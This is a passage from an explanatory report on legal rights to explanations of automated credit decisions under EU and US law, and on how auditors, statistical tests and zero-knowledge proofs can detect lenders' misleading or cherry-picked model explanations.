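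A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria can't apply its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. In *CJEU Issues Judgment On Balancing The Right Of Access* (2025), the law firm A&O Shearman expects disputes about when and how companies should hand over such information, and more work for the authorities.

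### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people affected by decisions in which a human also takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system from the Act's list, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The online guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the organisation using the system must provide this explanation, not the developer. The guide also says that the right applies in addition to GDPR rights, but Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it probably adds little for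 fully automated refusals.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, has applied since 2 August 2026.

A lender could still argue that it doesn't have to answer a request. The rule that classifies listed systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so the lender could claim that its system isn't legally high-risk yet. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules take effect, unless they later change the design significantly. Read literally, this could exempt a lender that starts using a model in November 2027 from Article 86 until it significantly changes the design. The European Union said the exemption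 was meant to give developers enough time and clarify their obligations, so a court might interpret it more narrowly.

Enforcement is also at an early stage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendments, reports that only a limited number of countries had told the European Commission which authority would be their contact point.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

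US law is more specific about what the letter must contain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. It can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough.

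The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose that applicants who only just passed have an average income of 52, 3 years of employment and a debt of 7:

| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
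|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 10 | 52 | 12 |
| Years employed | 8 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Debt | −20 | −12 | 8 | −14 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 58 | 30 | 50 | 22 |

The first comparison gives the Shapley values with their signs reversed, and a letter with two reasons would name employment and income. Under the second, the letter would name income and debt, and employment would drop from first place to last. The commentary accepts either method, and any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

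None of these laws prescribes a single explanation method or requires a test of faithfulness. The GDPR and the US rules both require the real reasons for a decision, so a lender that invents an explanation breaks the law, but someone other than the lender has to discover the violation.

### The case against explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues think that explanations produced after a decision can't serve their legal purpose when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation doesn't help with any of these. An expert who regularly explains decisions to the same people has a reputation to protect, but a lender may never deal with a refused applicant again, so it has less to lose by misleading them.

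They also argue that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision that an examiner could hold the lender to. The lender can choose among many reasonable explanation methods, settings, reference datasets and models. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. On German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a typical applicant under one model also worked under another. A lender could pick whichever model gave the more convenient explanations, and an examiner would find it hard to argue against the choice.

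Finally, Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are useless even if the examiner gets more access. The examiner has to be able to query the model just to check whether an explanation relates to it, and an examiner who can do that could look for discrimination directly.

This is good advice for an investigator who suspects that a lender treats men and women differently. It is much less convincing for the refused applicant, who can't query the model and wants to know about one decision. This applicant couldn't learn from approval rates for men and women that clearing the debt isn't enough. An explanation also commits the lender to a claim that the applicant can check. If the lender writes that an income of 62 would have been enough and then refuses the same application with that income, the applicant has evidence that either the letter was wrong or the model has changed.

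The lack of a single true explanation is also less serious than it sounds. Once somebody has fixed the question, the baseline and the settings, the Shapley values of −10, −12 and −8 are correct. The lender can still choose among correct answers, but a regulator could limit that choice by fixing the procedure in advance. Bordt and colleagues are right that no existing theory determines which procedure that should be, though regulators often have to choose one reasonable standard among several.

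The legal part of their argument is more out of date. In 2022 they wrote that the GDPR contains no general right to an explanation and that the draft AI Act would not create one. The CJEU has since recognised such a right for fully automated decisions, and the final Act includes a right to an explanation in Article 86. However, neither change makes explanations harder to manipulate.

### What each kind of access allows

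For the loan, an auditor could settle these questions with different kinds of access:

| Question | Letters only | Queries to the model | Model, code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would an income of 62 have secured the loan? | Only if someone with those details applies | Yes, with one query | Yes |
| Are the Shapley values right for the stated baseline? | At most, whether they add up | Yes, with eight queries | Yes |
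| Was the baseline a fair sample? | No | No | Yes, if the auditor can draw a new sample |
| Does changing sex alone change the score? | No | Yes, unless the model recognises the test | Yes, and the auditor can look for code that recognises tests |
| Is this the model that refused the applicant? | No | Only whether it gives the same result | Only with reliable records |
| Did the lender try other explanations first? | No | No | Only with reliable records |

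The same pattern appeared in audits of cherry-picked counterfactuals. Even auditors with full access to the stated procedure couldn't tell what else the lender had tried.

Applicants can pool their letters to look for contradictions, as they can with counterfactuals. But *Auditing Local Explanations Is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that such checks can need an enormous number of cases, especially when there are many features. An explanation like LIME's applies only to people similar to one applicant, and few others are similar enough to contradict it. Suppose each explanation covers a tenth of the range of every feature. If applicants were spread evenly, the chance that another applicant fell in the same region would be 1 in 1,000 with three features and 1 in 10²⁰ with 20. Real applicants are more alike than that, but the explanations in a few dozen letters would still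 rarely overlap.

Queries are a large improvement because the auditor chooses the cases. With code and data, the auditor can also check whether the lender implemented the explanation method correctly, and retrain the model to see how much the explanation depends on arbitrary choices. A regulator is much more likely than an applicant to get this access. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work. The AI Act lets market surveillance authorities request source code for high-risk systems, but only when they need it to check compliance with the Act's technical requirements and other tests were not enough. Those requirements don't apply until December 2027.

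### Detecting a misleading surrogate

Someone who has a model's decisions but not its code can sometimes detect fairwashing by a surrogate. In *Washing the Unwashable*, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022) proved that fairwashing is hard to avoid, because it depends partly on how unfair the original model is, which a better explanation can't change. They also proposed a test, FRAUD-Detect, that compares how closely a surrogate matches the model in each group. The differences between groups were significantly larger for surrogates built to mislead than for honest ones, and the test still worked against an opponent who knew about it.

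The earlier example with 500 men and 500 women shows why this can work. The surrogate's overall fidelity was 97.5%, but it differed from the network only in approving 25 more women, so its fidelity was 100% for men and 95% for women.

A more careful lender could spread the errors across both groups. Its surrogate could approve 13 women the model refused and refuse 12 men the model approved, which also halves the gap from 10 percentage points to 5. Fidelity would then be 97.4% for women and 97.6% for men, so comparing the two figures would reveal almost nothing. The auditor also has to check the direction of the errors, since every one either turns a woman's refusal into an approval or a man's approval into a refusal.

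A surrogate built in good faith can also fit one group worse than another, for example because that group is small, so an uneven result justifies investigation but doesn't prove deception. The test also needs decisions for many people whose group is known, so a single applicant who has only a surrogate's explanation of one refusal can't run it.

### Proving that the lender followed its procedure

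Cryptography offers a way to check some of this without seeing the model. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, used such proofs for LIME explanations, as a partial answer to Bordt and colleagues. For a loan, their system would work like this:

1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the lender can't later pretend that it came from different ones.
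2. The applicant sends their details and a random number.
3. The lender combines that number with a secret one of its own, to which it has also committed, and uses the result to generate the altered copies that LIME needs. It runs the model on them and fits the explanation.
4. The lender sends back the decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out these steps correctly with the committed model. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

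The applicant's random number prevents a trick described earlier, in which a provider reruns a method with different seeds until it likes the result.

Proofs of this kind are slow, so Yadav and colleagues avoided proving every calculation. LIME looks for the weights w with the lowest error l(w), including a penalty for large weights. The lender doesn't have to prove how it found them. It supplies another number, g, which is mathematically guaranteed to be no higher than the lowest possible error, and the proof confirms that

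l(w) − g ≤ ε

The explanation's error is then at most ε above the best possible. Checking this takes much less work than repeating the search.

They tested the system with neural networks on three datasets about income and credit, using 300 altered copies per explanation. The slowest version of ordinary LIME took about a minute and a half to prove. They recommend a simpler version that gives every copy equal weight, and compared it with a variant called BorderLIME:

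| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

BorderLIME searches for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there. This helps when small changes to the application don't affect the yes-or-no decision that LIME is explaining.

An applicant could easily check such a proof at home. How much computing the lender would need to produce one is less certain, because these networks had only two layers of 16 units, or fewer than 700 weights, and ran on a server with 64 processors. A larger model would take longer, but a lender that has days to send a letter could probably wait several minutes.

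#### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the explanation came from the stated procedure and the committed model, but not that the explanation is faithful. If the lender commits to a model like those in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, LIME would run as promised and attribute the decision to a harmless feature instead of race, and the proof would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent this. They suggest adding a proof of how the lender trained the model. That proof could expose a training objective that rewards misleading explanations, but it wouldn't show that the stated objective and data were good choices.

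LIME's settings can cause a similar problem. In *ExpProof*, the lender may publish the settings or commit to them without revealing them. A hidden commitment stops the lender from changing the settings for each applicant, but the lender could still use the same misleading settings for everyone. It can also try many models and settings before committing to any. A regulator that wanted to use such proofs would therefore have to require the lender to publish the settings, and ideally would choose them itself.

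Even so, the proof would have dealt with the most obvious problem in CK's case. If Dun & Bradstreet had been required to prove every score against one public commitment, and the phone company had also checked the proof, Dun & Bradstreet could not have used one model for the phone company and another for CK's explanation. It could have provided the proof without revealing its trade secret.

Lenders could make better use of the same technique by proving counterfactuals. To show that the committed model would approve the applicant at an income of 62, with employment and debt unchanged, the lender has to prove one run of the model instead of 300. The claim is only about that run's output, so a valid proof shows that it is true of the committed model. The applicant still wouldn't know why the letter mentioned a higher income instead of 5.5 more years of employment.
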